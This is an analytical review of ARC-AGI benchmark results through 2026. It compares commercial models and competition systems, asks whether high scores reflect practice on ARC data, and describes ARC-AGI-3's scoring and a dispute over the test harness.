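| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's review of the year (2025), and those for early 2026 come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026). An earlier version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle in 2025, so Google nearly doubled the score within months and cut the cost by more than 80%.

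Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed the average test-taker. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, equivalent to 115 of the 120 puzzles. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. All three scores are within about two and a half puzzles of one another, so we can no longer use the benchmark to determine which of these models is best.

### Refinement loops and running code

Poetiq's software puts a commercial model inside a refinement loop, where the model proposes a solution, gets feedback from the software and revises it. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, but at 38 times the cost. Poetiq reported similar accuracy from Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. The Decoder reported that the system scored 75% with the newer GPT-5.2 on puzzles outside the semi-private set. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC and might not carry over to real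 problems.

The December 2025 result supported Chollet's claim about architecture, because the best verified score so far came from Poetiq's method, which Vahdati and colleagues describe as the iterative transformation of programs. But Gemini 3 Deep Think soon scored 30 points higher at less than half the cost, without Poetiq's software. ARC Prize had expected AI companies to build loops like Poetiq's into their own systems. Google may have done this, though we can't tell from the score alone. If it did, Deep Think's score would be compatible with the architecture claim.

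Running code on the examples helped Greenblatt's system raise GPT-4o's score in 2024, but two systems from 2025 suggest that a loop can check proposals without code. Jeremy Berman, whose 2024 system evolved Python functions, switched to evolving instructions in plain language. E. Pang's system used Python and built up a library of reusable code as it worked, much as Chollet recommends. Both systems repeatedly generated candidates and tested them against the solved examples. According to Vahdati and colleagues, Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and Pang's scored 77.1%.

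If running code were essential, Berman's system should have done much worse. The comparison isn't controlled, because the systems differed in other ways too. A better experiment would give one model the same puzzles and number of attempts, with and without an interpreter. But the near tie makes it harder to maintain that the program has to be executable, as the architecture claim requires. Both systems used feedback from the examples.

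### Whether the models had practised

Chollet told Patel in 2024 that a high score wouldn't count if the model had trained on large numbers of generated puzzles resembling the test. By the end of 2025, he and his colleagues suspected that something similar had happened on both static benchmarks. In *ARC Prize 2025* they argue that reasoning models can "overfit" a benchmark without having seen its hidden puzzles, because a model that has trained on plenty of public ARC material needs to adapt only a little if the hidden puzzles are similar enough. They could not tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional.

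Their main evidence is a line of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores its grids as digits, and by convention 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Even a model that knew the ten colours would have had a one in 90 chance of guessing both correctly. *ARC-AGI-3* repeated the argument in March 2026.

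This is convincing evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data and recognised the format, but much weaker evidence about why it scored well. The colour code is public, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't help anyone discover that holes in a rectangle form a key. ARC Prize acknowledged that it did not know how much the familiarity had helped. One way to find out would be to replace only the digits with unfamiliar symbols and see how far the score fell.

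The foundation matched ARC-AGI-2's public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. This makes scores on the sets easier to compare, but it may also make the public puzzles better practice for the hidden ones.

Outsiders know more about practice in open systems than in commercial ones. One public tool generates unlimited new instances of the rules in ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, went further by generating new puzzles and trained its model on 3.26 million samples, including variations. A later release of its model, with about four billion parameters, scored 29.72% on hidden puzzles.

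Millions of practice samples didn't get a small model anywhere near 85%. Practice may still have been important for the commercial models, which could have learned more from the same material and had more computing power when answering. The result also doesn't establish a limit for small systems, since a competition entry reached 91.25% in 2026. Vahdati and colleagues suggest that commercial gains "may mostly come from massive synthetic-data coverage". This is a reasonable suspicion, but it can't be confirmed without the companies' training data, which they point out is secret.

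### Reasoning and knowledge

The foundation concludes more broadly from the same evidence that current AI can reliably automate a kind of task if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the domain and something can check the answers. It cites success in mathematics and programming competitions as well as on ARC-AGI-2. It maintains that human reasoning "is not similarly bound to knowledge".

That contrast is too strong, because people also reason better about subjects they know, and Chollet's own definition of intelligence allows for priors. A more defensible claim is that people need much less exposure to a domain before they can reason about it. This fits his 2019 formula, but testing it would require estimating how much relevant training each model had received.

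GPT-5.5's results in the spring of 2026 gave the claim some support. The model scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.43% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Static grids had been public since 2019, while the games were new, so a model that depended on familiar material should have shown such a gap. But the games also require exploration and memory over many moves, which could explain the gap equally well. By November the leading models had closed the gap.

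Nobody measures knowledge coverage in advance, so defenders of the claim can fit it to any result, as in Chollet's answer to Patel about Gemini 1.5. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand which domains a given model had covered.

### Hidden puzzles and falling costs

The scores come from unpublished puzzles, which is the obvious reply to the charge of practice. AI companies help fund the ARC Prize foundation, but it says sponsors get no privileged access to the puzzles. Even so, *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the semi-private puzzles "carry some risk of leakage". The fully private set avoids this risk, but a commercial model that runs only on its maker's servers can't be tested on it without exposing the puzzles.

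The designers also tried to prevent the reuse of whole solutions. They compared the candidate puzzles and removed overlaps where one program would probably have solved two of them. If they did this well, a model could not solve a hidden puzzle by retrieving the complete program for a public one. It would have to change the program or combine parts of several. In the Patel interview, Chollet had distinguished this kind of recombination from the retrieval he attributed to language models.

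ARC Prize doesn't dispute that the models adapt, and *ARC Prize 2025* says they can handle tasks somewhat removed from what they know. The remaining disagreement is about how far removed the hidden puzzles were. Chollet's claim in June 2024 was much broader, since he expected language models to fail at such puzzles altogether.

Falling costs help answer another objection, that the models were succeeding by trying huge numbers of possibilities. GPT-5.5 scored 31 points more than Poetiq's system had with Gemini 3 Pro, at about a seventeenth of the cost. It cost $1.87 per puzzle, compared with the $17 the foundation had spent on human testers and the $2 to $5 it thought people could do the work for. On ARC-AGI-1, Vahdati and colleagues compare o3's 87.5% at roughly $4,500 per puzzle with GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% at $11.64. They attribute most of the saving to fewer parallel attempts. If the newer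 model scored higher with far fewer attempts, high scores can't depend on mass sampling.

But a low cost per puzzle doesn't rule out practice, because familiar problems are usually quicker to solve. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000. The shorter reasoning might reflect an efficient insight or a well-rehearsed pattern. Cost per puzzle also excludes training, so it doesn't measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, which counts the experience a system needed to acquire its skill.

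### The drop from version 1 to version 2

If models did well on the older puzzles only because they had practised them, they should have done much worse on the newer ones. Vahdati and colleagues looked for this drop in a survey of 82 approaches. They conclude that every type of method, whether program synthesis, neural networks or a mixture, scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They see this as evidence of "fundamental limitations" in combining known operations in new ways.

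Their conclusion rests on less data than the number of approaches suggests. Only 15 of the papers they used for evaluation reported results on ARC-AGI-2, and their main chart compares seven systems. Some of their figures also fall outside the stated range. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 93.0% to 68.8%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think's dropped by only about an eighth, from 96.0% to 84.6%. The scores of MindsAI's competition entries fell more than fourfold.

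Later scores from ARC Prize make the pattern clearer:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 87.5% | 42.4% | 52% |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | 74.0% | 23.5% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 10.3% | 81% |

The drop has almost disappeared for the best models but remains large for weaker ones. Some drop is expected because puzzles in the second version take more steps, an average of 2.7 compared with 1.3 in the first, according to the survey. If a model gets each step right independently with the same probability, a score of 87.5% on the first version implies about 90% reliability per step and a score of about 76% on the second. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on the second, so extra steps alone don't explain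 its drop.

Vahdati and colleagues treat the number of steps as the only systematic difference between the two versions, but the designers also made the grids larger and added more objects. Larger grids had caused trouble for earlier models even when the rule stayed the same, as Bober-Irizar found with o1-mini. Smaller models may therefore fail partly because they lose track of the grid, not only because they can't combine rules.

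The survey correctly reported that most 2025 systems lost at least half their score on the new version, but its conclusion that every method shares a fundamental limit was wrong, because within eight months GPT-6.2 was losing only 3%. Practice could have contributed to this recovery, but it doesn't easily explain why the weaker models still do so badly, since their developers can generate synthetic puzzles too. More capable models may learn more from the same practice.

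## Purpose-built systems in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Chollet's second prediction was that the people winning the ARC competition would be those who merged deep learning with program search. It failed in the 2024 competition. The scores of the commercial models that passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 are of little help in judging the prediction, because the companies behind them keep their designs secret. The competition is a better test because ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code before they get an official score. Entrants can't use the internet or commercial models, and in 2025 and 2026, an ARC-AGI-2 entry had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles.

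### The 2025 winners

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, won in 2025 with 24.03%, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. It built on the ARChitects' 2024 system. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the version NVARC released takes five steps for each puzzle:

1. It trains a fresh set of add-on weights on 128 variations of the solved examples, made from eight orientations and 16 colourings.
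2. It turns the test input into 16 versions of the same kind.
3. It searches over finished grids for each version, as the ARChitects' system did, but with a stricter cut-off of 20%.
4. The model rates each surviving grid under eight further variations of the puzzle.
5. The system submits the two grids that it found most often and that the model rated most probable.

NVARC therefore searches over weights by gradient descent, and then over finished grids. It uses programs only to make training data beforehand. The team had a language model write new puzzles along with code to generate them, and about 90% of the 104,539 training puzzles were synthetic. The competition allowed this, although Chollet had told Patel that something similar would be cheating.

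Training on more synthetic puzzles may not help much. Two researchers in Hanoi continued training NVARC's model on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles, which raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules, checking that each rule behaved differently from the others. No model they trained on the synthetic puzzles did better than the one trained on real puzzles. But the synthetic puzzles weren't much like ARC's. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their example pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

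The runners-up did not search over programs either. The ARChitects (2025) got 16.94% on the public leaderboard with an updated version of their 2024 approach, decided this would not be enough, and switched to a model that fills in hidden cells and revises its own output. They finished second on the private set with 16.53%. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, again using test-time training.

### Very small networks

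The competition also gave prizes for papers, and two of the top three in 2025 described networks far smaller than most language models. First prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, compared with NVARC's four billion. It starts with a guess at the answer and a block of internal numbers used as working memory. The network updates the working memory several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the released version of o3 scored 6.5%. A follow-up, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), reports 50.0% and 8.3%.

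This small network revises a single answer without generating alternatives to compare. It does not search over programs, and it does not search over weights while answering. *ARC Prize 2025* misleadingly groups it with methods that train a new network on one puzzle alone. The follow-up used the same training recipe, which runs through many puzzles and their variations 100,000 times, with tasks from ConceptARC added.

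CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with a new, randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle only, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The training searches for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, on the theory that a rule that compresses the examples well is probably the right one. The network's prediction for the missing grid is the answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

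CompressARC looks for this short description by gradient descent on the weights, with no branching search. Its scores are low, but they can't come from a large store of learned patterns because it has no pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports results for a small transformer that also searches weights. Trained from scratch on the training puzzles and the solved examples of the test puzzles, it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

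### Models that write programs

The second paper prize in 2025 went to SOAR, a system by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer that does what Chollet recommended. It uses an open language model to write Python programs for a puzzle, runs them and revises the promising ones. It then fine-tunes the model on its own attempts, so that the next round of search starts with a better model. ARC Prize lists SOAR's best score on ARC-AGI-1 as 52%. Greenblatt had needed GPT-4o to get about 50% on the public puzzles.

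SOAR searches over programs while solving a puzzle and adjusts its weights between rounds. It also learns without human-written solutions or a hand-made library of operations. This answers an old complaint that researchers supply most of the intelligence in program search when they choose the operations.

The method transferred badly to ARC-AGI-2. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes about three months of work by Trelis and Lewis Hemens to extend SOAR to the newer puzzles. Their final score was 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120. NVARC solved more than ten times as many hidden puzzles on the same hardware. This is the most direct test of program writing under the 2025 limits, but it is only one attempt, and a stronger model might have written better programs.

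### Program search without a neural network

Nicky Case and Nora Danger ran the opposite experiment to CompressARC with AlexNot, a system that has no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes an evolutionary search for human-readable programs that compress a puzzle's examples. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the core knowledge that Chollet described in 2019, guide the search.

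AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the public ARC-AGI-2 set. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of CPU time and cost $0.000035. The similar program that won in 2020 scored 1.6% on the semi-private set. The public puzzles may have been easier for AlexNot because its designers could study them, but pure program search had clearly improved.

AlexNot and CompressARC both look for the shortest description of a puzzle. AlexNot solved about three times as much of ARC-AGI-2 with far less computing power, so searching over programs seems to have been the better way to apply that principle. But AlexNot also benefited from its designers' knowledge, while CompressARC had only what its own designers had built into the structure of its network.

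Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, and the combined system scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. They present this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together, but the gain was small. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% by itself in the Hanoi researchers' runs, so AlexNot added perhaps two and a half points. Scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC-based system have a standard deviation of about two points, so some of that gain could be luck. NVARC probably already solved most of the hidden puzzles that AlexNot could solve.

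### From 24% to 91% in 2026

The target for 2026 was 85% within the Kaggle limits, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Four teams beat it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% on the private set. Tufa Labs, a small independent research company, came second. A model with 76 million parameters, about one fiftieth the size of NVARC's, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than NVARC and AlexNot had managed together.

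The cause of the top scores is harder to establish. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which would describe nearly every system in this section. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives Chen's score but not the method. Even finding a program search in a winner's code would not show that the search produced the score. Someone would have to remove the search and run the system again, as Franzen and colleagues did with the parts of their system.

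Under the hardware limits, no team could have reached 85% by having an open model with 27 billion parameters write programs in bulk. The Hanoi researchers calculated that a model of this size can write about 21 million tokens in the twelve hours allowed, or some 88,000 per puzzle. Greenblatt's method used around 8,000 programs per puzzle, which would leave 11 tokens for each, too few to write a useful function. A smaller model could write more. Any search over programs had to be narrow or use symbolic operations that take little compute, as AlexNot does.

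The Hanoi researchers' 2026 entries fit program writing within these limits. Their solver has a reasoning model think about a puzzle at length and predict the grid. The model then writes a Python program for the rule, and the solver checks the program on the solved examples. If the program passes, its output becomes the second of the two permitted answers. These second answers were usually right.

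This and other changes raised the semi-private score of a 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model from 26.81% to 44.03%. One of them was better scheduling, which gave every puzzle one long attempt before any got a second. ARC Prize had measured the same model at about 42% without these changes or a time limit. The whole procedure, including the programs, therefore did little more than make up for the shortage of time. The researchers' best result, 56.67%, came from a larger Alibaba model that could call a program-checking tool while it worked. They didn't publish a comparable score without the tool, so it is unclear how much the tool helped.

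### Small models playing games

The 2026 competition had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which entrants' systems had nine hours to play 110 hidden games on a single graphics processor. That allowed about 280 seconds per game, according to *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026). Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second.

Tufa's entry at the halfway point in June, called the Duck, used an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize (2026) describes how the Duck put the game's state into Python variables. The model reasoned about them, wrote and ran code, made a move, looked at the result and began again. To stay within the model's memory, the software kept discarding the oldest messages.

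Tufa found that hand-made tools made the model worse and that letting it improvise worked better. It credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model pictures as well as text. The podcast MLST, which Tufa sponsors, describes the company's outlook as a case against hand-built software around models in its notes to an interview with Tufa. Tufa's experience fits poorly with the older kind of program search, which depended on libraries that researchers wrote by hand, but conflicts less with Chollet's proposal, in which the system builds its own library.

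The Duck wrote programs, but the description doesn't mention a search among many candidate programs. It used code much as a person uses a calculator and a notepad. The second and third entries in June, both built on an open model from Google, wrote no code. They chose their next moves directly from pictures of the board. Writing code may therefore have helped, but it wasn't necessary, and Tufa's final score doesn't show whether the company still relied on it by November.

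Most entries did far worse than Tufa's. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an open system that scored 16.53% on the hidden games and argues that perception mattered more than planning. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* tests a neural network that learned each game's rules by predicting the next screen. The network scored 0.20%, though it did fairly well on public games held out of its training.

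The best evidence that explicit programs help comes from outside the competition. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had commercial models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the record of play and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% without the software. The researchers reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which inflates the new score but can't account for the 82-point gap.

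### What each system searched

| System | Method | What it searches for each puzzle or game | Score | Set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC (2025) | Synthetic data and test-time training | Weights, then grids | 24.03% | ARC-AGI-2, private | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | Small network revises its answer | Neither programs nor weights | about 8% | ARC-AGI-2, public | – |
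| CompressARC (2025) | New network for each puzzle | Weights | about 4% | ARC-AGI-2 | – |
| SOAR (2025) | Model writes programs and trains on its attempts | Programs | up to 52% | ARC-AGI-1 | – |
| AlexNot (2026) | Evolution of programs, no neural network | Programs | 13.33% | ARC-AGI-2, public | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| AlexNot with NVARC (2026) | Both of the above | Programs, weights and grids | 31.53% | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | Within Kaggle limits |
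| Hanoi entry (2026) | Reasoning model with a program checker | A few programs | 56.67% | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Within Kaggle limits |
| Fields Model (2026) | "Symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" | Unclear | 91.25% | ARC-AGI-2, private | Within Kaggle limits |
| Tufa Labs (2026) | Small model running Python (June version) | Unclear for the final version | 72.56% | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | One processor for nine hours |

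Explicit program search was not necessary to win in 2025, since all three leading teams did without it. Where researchers added it to a neural system, it usually helped, but by very different amounts. AlexNot added a few points to NVARC's score, while Zeng and colleagues' software raised a commercial model's score from poor to near-perfect. The difference may be partly due to what each system used the program for. In a static puzzle, a program only has to produce one grid, which a network can often predict directly, whereas an agent playing a game can use a program of the rules to try out moves without those moves counting against it.

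### Compared with commercial models

NVIDIA presented NVARC's win as a small model beating far larger and more expensive ones. But by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead of NVARC, at 11 times the cost per puzzle. Commercial models reached 85% months before the 2026 competition closed.

The specialised systems nearly caught up with the commercial models on score and remained much cheaper. Chen's score fell between those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, although the commercial models were tested on a different hidden set. The hardware limits were the same as in 2025, so his system probably cost about $0.20 per puzzle, roughly a ninth of GPT-5.5's cost. The contrast was greater on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize spent $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra in September, and the model scored 62.7% with the standard software. Tufa scored 72.56% on a separate set of hidden games, using one graphics processor for nine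 hours.

Adding specialised software to commercial models was less economical. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that collected many candidate answers and had a model read the reasoning behind all of them before choosing one. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 by itself scored four points lower at under a tenth of the cost.

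These costs exclude development. Entrants spent about seven months adapting their systems to one kind of test, and 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across both tracks. The entrants also relied on open models that other companies had trained for general use. Without any adaptation to the competition, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model did far better than NVARC, so better general models may explain a good part of the rise from 24% to 91%.

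### Verdict on program search in the competitions

The second prediction was wrong for 2025, as it had been for 2024. The winners combined deep learning with test-time training, but they did not build their systems around a search over programs. *ARC Prize 2025* counts a network's weights as a "task-specific solver program" and so describes their work as program refinement, but that description supports only the broad claim.

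The forecast is still unsettled for 2026. Chollet set no deadline, so if the code of Fields Model and the other winners depends on a search over programs, the forecast will still have come true, though two years late. That would show that merging the two methods can win, but not that success requires it. The evidence is worse for Chollet on the part of the forecast about the people making the most progress towards near-term AGI, because the most capable general systems of 2026 were commercial reasoning models, and nobody outside their makers has shown that they are built around a search over discrete programs.

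## ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to near-perfect scores in 2026

When Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and it usually needed fewer moves than people did. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models. The higher scores also raised doubts about whether the early results had measured the models or the software that ARC Prize used to test them.

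### What the games ask of a player

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and the first serves as a tutorial. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

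The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, names four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The public game cd82 uses all four. The player presses keys to discover that one action rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, then works out how the bucket's position affects the result. The player also has to guess that the pattern in the top left corner is the target, and then find a sequence of turns and dips that reproduces it.

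The designers tried to make each game new. If one program could play two games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs, they treated the games as too similar. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that luck would not beat any level after the tutorial. They had learned that this second check was necessary from a trial competition in summer 2025, which Tufa Labs won with a score of 12.58%, using a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen. ARC Prize acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* that some of the trial games were "too friendly to random search".

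### How the scoring works

For each level that an AI system completes, its score is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human number. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 moves and the AI takes 25. It scores (20 ÷ 25)², or 64%. If it takes 40 moves, it scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the human number, which is 100 moves here, and the level then counts as zero.

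Later levels count for more in a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. If the AI scores 64% on the first level and 25% on the second, then gets stuck on the third, its score is (1 × 64% + 2 × 25%) ÷ 15, or 7.6%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level in three times the human number of moves would score only 11%. In March, a critic quoted in a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* complained that the scores therefore didn't show how many levels the models had completed. But squaring can't explain scores below 1%, which show that the early models were failing to solve the games. Because of the cut-off, any completed level scores at least 4%, so a model that finished every level would score at least 4% overall. A score of 0.5% is about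 what a model would get by finishing the first level at human speed in four of the 55 semi-private games and nothing else.

The same critic had a stronger objection to the human baseline, which in March was the second-best player's number of moves. By April ARC Prize had switched to roughly the median among players who completed the level. For example, if the second-best person took 20 moves and the median person 30, a model that took 40 would score 25% on the old baseline and 56% on the new one. The change may be why ARC Prize announced 0.26% for frontier AI at launch, while the April version of the technical report lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%.

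### Why people score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished on first sight, without training. "Humans score 100%" therefore means only that every game in the benchmark can be solved by some people. ARC Prize reports 458 participants.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester would have scored much lower, at 48% on the scale used for models. The average can be this low even if most people finish a game. For example, six out of ten people might finish a five-level game and average 70%, because some of them use more moves than the baseline. The other four might finish only the first two levels, equally efficiently, and score 14%. The average would then be about 48%.

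A human figure well under 100% is to be expected, although OpenAI had an interest in a low one. The baseline comes only from people who completed the level, and about half of them needed more moves than the median. Comparing a model's average with "100%" therefore holds it to a standard that the typical tester didn't meet.

### Nine months of scores

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize reported results from one official harness until September 2026 and now reports results from two. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

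| 2026 | Model | Set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Official | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Official | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Semi-private | Official | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
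| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
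| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |

The June score comes from *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026), and the December scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon without naming the harness. These are probably Provider Adapter scores, because the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon in the same list match their Provider Adapter results.

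Scores on the public and semi-private games are only roughly comparable, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which are harder. Its April report describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while its current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games.

Most models were still far behind the leaders at the end of 2026. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9%) but far higher on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4%). The harness might explain some of that gap, but a model that does well on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles won't necessarily do well on ARC-AGI-3's games.

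### How the models failed in May

After GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of the two models on the public games. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure:

- The model saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never concluded that it should use the two together to copy the target, and it scored zero.
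- The model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted moves testing the wrong ideas.
- The model beat a level without understanding why. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept its old theory and got no further.

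The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 generated more ideas, including some correct ones, but rarely settled on any of them. In one game it identified that objects moved as mirror images, then went back to guessing whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

These failures fit Chollet's account of language models well. A system that retrieves the closest stored pattern might well mistake an unfamiliar game for Breakout, and Opus 4.7 had both of the ideas it needed in cd82 but did not combine them. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.5, which did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode designed to draw out explanations. A larger problem emerged in July, when OpenAI offered another explanation for why a model might keep abandoning good ideas.

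### The dispute over the harness

In the official test, ARC Prize used the same short prompt to tell every model that it was playing a game and should try to win. The model's visible reply carried over to the next turn, but its hidden reasoning did not. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest messages.

Under that limit, the history could hold no more than 42 screens, because each screen has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. The sixth level of a public game called vc33 takes about 50 moves, so by the end of it the history no longer included the start of the level or anything from earlier levels.

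The foundation kept the setup simple because it wanted to measure the models, not the ingenuity of people who build software around them, and it argued that a future AGI would not need such help. It had also tested a harness from Duke University that let models search their own history by running Python code. The Duke researchers had developed it on three public games. On another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on a further one, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that gains from such software don't carry over to unseen games. Its evidence is mixed, because the researchers had not had access to the game on which the model scored 97.1%.

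OpenAI began its own investigation because GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 seemed out of line with the model's other abilities. The model had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. OpenAI's researchers found that on ARC-AGI-3 the model had to work out the game afresh after every move. It could see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them.

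They then kept the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and turned on compaction, which replaces old history with a summary when space runs out. Together, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to a sixth. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general-purpose settings fair if the developer had not made them for ARC-AGI-3 and if all its customers could use them. He acknowledged that this created "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thought it acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. The Decoder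 read his reply as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The test may not have disadvantaged Claude in the same way, since Anthropic's interface reportedly already had features that OpenAI's older one lacked.

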